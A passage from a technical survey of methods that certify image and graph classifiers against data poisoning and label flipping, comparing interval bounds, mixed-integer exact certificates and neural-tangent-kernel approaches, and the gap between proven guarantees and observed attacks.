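*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) analyses an ordinary training run, whereas smoothing and partition voting change how the developer builds the classifier. The method tracks lower and upper limits on the values each parameter could take under the permitted attacks. Before each training step, it bounds the gradients that clean and poisoned examples could produce, then widens the limits accordingly. If the final network gives an input the same class for every parameter setting within the limits, no permitted attack can change that prediction.

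These limits contain every parameter setting that poisoning can reach, whereas the reachability threshold gives a minimum amount of poison needed to reach one particular setting. Calculating the limits typically takes less than twice as long as normal training. But they can grow much faster than the real effect of poisoning, because the method treats each parameter and its gradient as if they could take their worst values independently.

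For example, suppose the gradient of a parameter equals the parameter itself, the learning rate is 0.1, and the current limits are 0.9 and 1.1. Real training would move 0.9 to 0.81 and 1.1 to 0.99, which shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.18. The interval method uses only the fact that the gradient is between 0.9 and 1.1. It subtracts the largest possible step from the lower limit and the smallest from the upper limit, giving 0.79 and 1.01, so the gap grows to 0.22. After 50 steps, the real gap would be about 0.001 and the calculated one about 23.

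Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds tend to loosen quickly as networks get deeper, and they are weaker with more than two classes. The limit on poisoned examples applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset, and the method assumes a fixed random initialization and data order. On MNIST, it beat smoothing only for small numbers of flips and never beat partition voting.

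The largest network in the tests was PilotNet, a convolutional network that predicts steering angles. Sosnin and colleagues retrained only its final, fully connected layers and limited how far the attacker could change each angle. In a test on retinal scans, they retrained only the last part of a small convolutional network to recognise an additional disease. Half of the 6,000 scans in each batch showed the new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong.

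*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tightens the limits with mixed-integer programming, which searches over yes-or-no choices as well as continuous numbers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole training run and the final prediction as a single problem. Solving it gives both the strongest possible attack and an exact certificate, but the method has so far succeeded only on small linear models.

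### Exact certificates for very wide networks

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that an infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss behaves like a support vector machine, which makes it easier to analyse than an ordinary network. The machine compares two inputs using the neural tangent kernel, which is the dot product of the network's gradients for those inputs, averaged over random starting parameters. The conditions for an optimal support vector machine are simple enough to combine with the choice of flips in one mixed-integer problem, and solving it shows exactly whether a given number of flips can change a prediction.

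The computation required grows exponentially in the worst case, so Sabanayagam and colleagues used only 10 or 20 labelled examples per class. They tested networks with up to four hidden layers that classify nodes in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. In one two-class test with 20 labels, the attacker could flip 5% of them, which is one label. Certified accuracy was then 79.1% for the most robust design, 52.8% for another graph network and 22.7% for a multilayer perceptron that ignored the links. In networks with skip connections, which carry information past some layers, adding layers either reduced robustness or had little effect on it.

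Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that attackers who could flip four of the 20 labels could change any single prediction by choosing the right four. But the same four flips have to serve for the whole test set, and whichever four they chose, more than 40% of the predictions were guaranteed to stay the same. Certificates for individual predictions, including those from smoothing and partition voting, therefore understate how much accuracy a model keeps under one attack.

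The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference from the support vector machine is at most proportional to ln(w)/√w with high probability. Going from a thousand units to a million reduces this bound by a factor of only about 16. An infinitely wide network of this kind also keeps the same kernel throughout training, so unlike an ordinary deep network, it doesn't learn new features.

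### The strongest guarantees so far

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) made exact certificates fast enough for all of CIFAR-10. They regularise the support vector machine so strongly that every training example gets the same weight. With two classes, each label then contributes a fixed amount to the score of a test input, and the best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first. If the contributions are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, the score is 1.1. Flipping the label that contributes 0.5 lowers the score to 0.1. Flipping one that contributes 0.4 as well lowers it to −0.7, which changes the predicted class, so the certificate covers one flip.

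For a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10, they certified some test images against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Partition voting with 1,000 models cannot certify more than 500 flips. The same calculation also improves partition voting, because it finds how many flips each model can withstand instead of assuming that one flip is enough to change its vote. In one version, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000, so dividing the data among more models does not always help.

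The median of 219 is lower than the 392 that Levine and Feizi had already reached with 1,000 models, although the new method is more precise. Levine and Feizi took their median over all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues included only correctly classified ones. The two studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the methods of proof.

The exact CIFAR-10 certificate also covers less of a deep network than the paper's title might suggest. The certified network has one hidden layer with no non-linear activation, so its output is a linear function of its inputs. Those inputs are features from a separate deep network trained without labels. The CIFAR-10 certificates for 175 and 392 flips also cover linear classifiers on such features. In all three cases, flipped labels cannot affect the deep network that produces the features.

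For graph networks, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a label-flipping certificate that scales to ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with about 169,000 papers. This is a big advance over certifying graphs with 10 or 20 labels per class.

### The gap between proof and observation

None of these methods offers a useful guarantee for an ordinary deep network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Smoothing and partition voting require a different classifier, the exact certificates require extremely wide networks, and the interval bounds become too loose. The best evidence about ordinary networks comes from attacks. FLIP planted a nearly perfect backdoor in ResNet-32 with 1,000 flipped labels, which sets an upper limit on how many flips an attacker needs, but the proven lower limit is close to zero.

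With 20,000 random flips, or 40% of the labels, standard training still reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at its best epoch. That is about 50 times the 392 flips that partition voting certifies for half of the images. Much of this difference arises because the certificate covers the worst possible flips for each image separately, while the experiment measured average accuracy under random flips.

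The gap is much smaller for models designed so that their robustness can be proved. When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own smoothed classifier, they needed reasonably close to the certified number of flips. The two-class version of Mohgaonkar and colleagues' strongly regularised model has no gap, because the same calculation finds the smallest successful attack and proves that fewer flips would fail.
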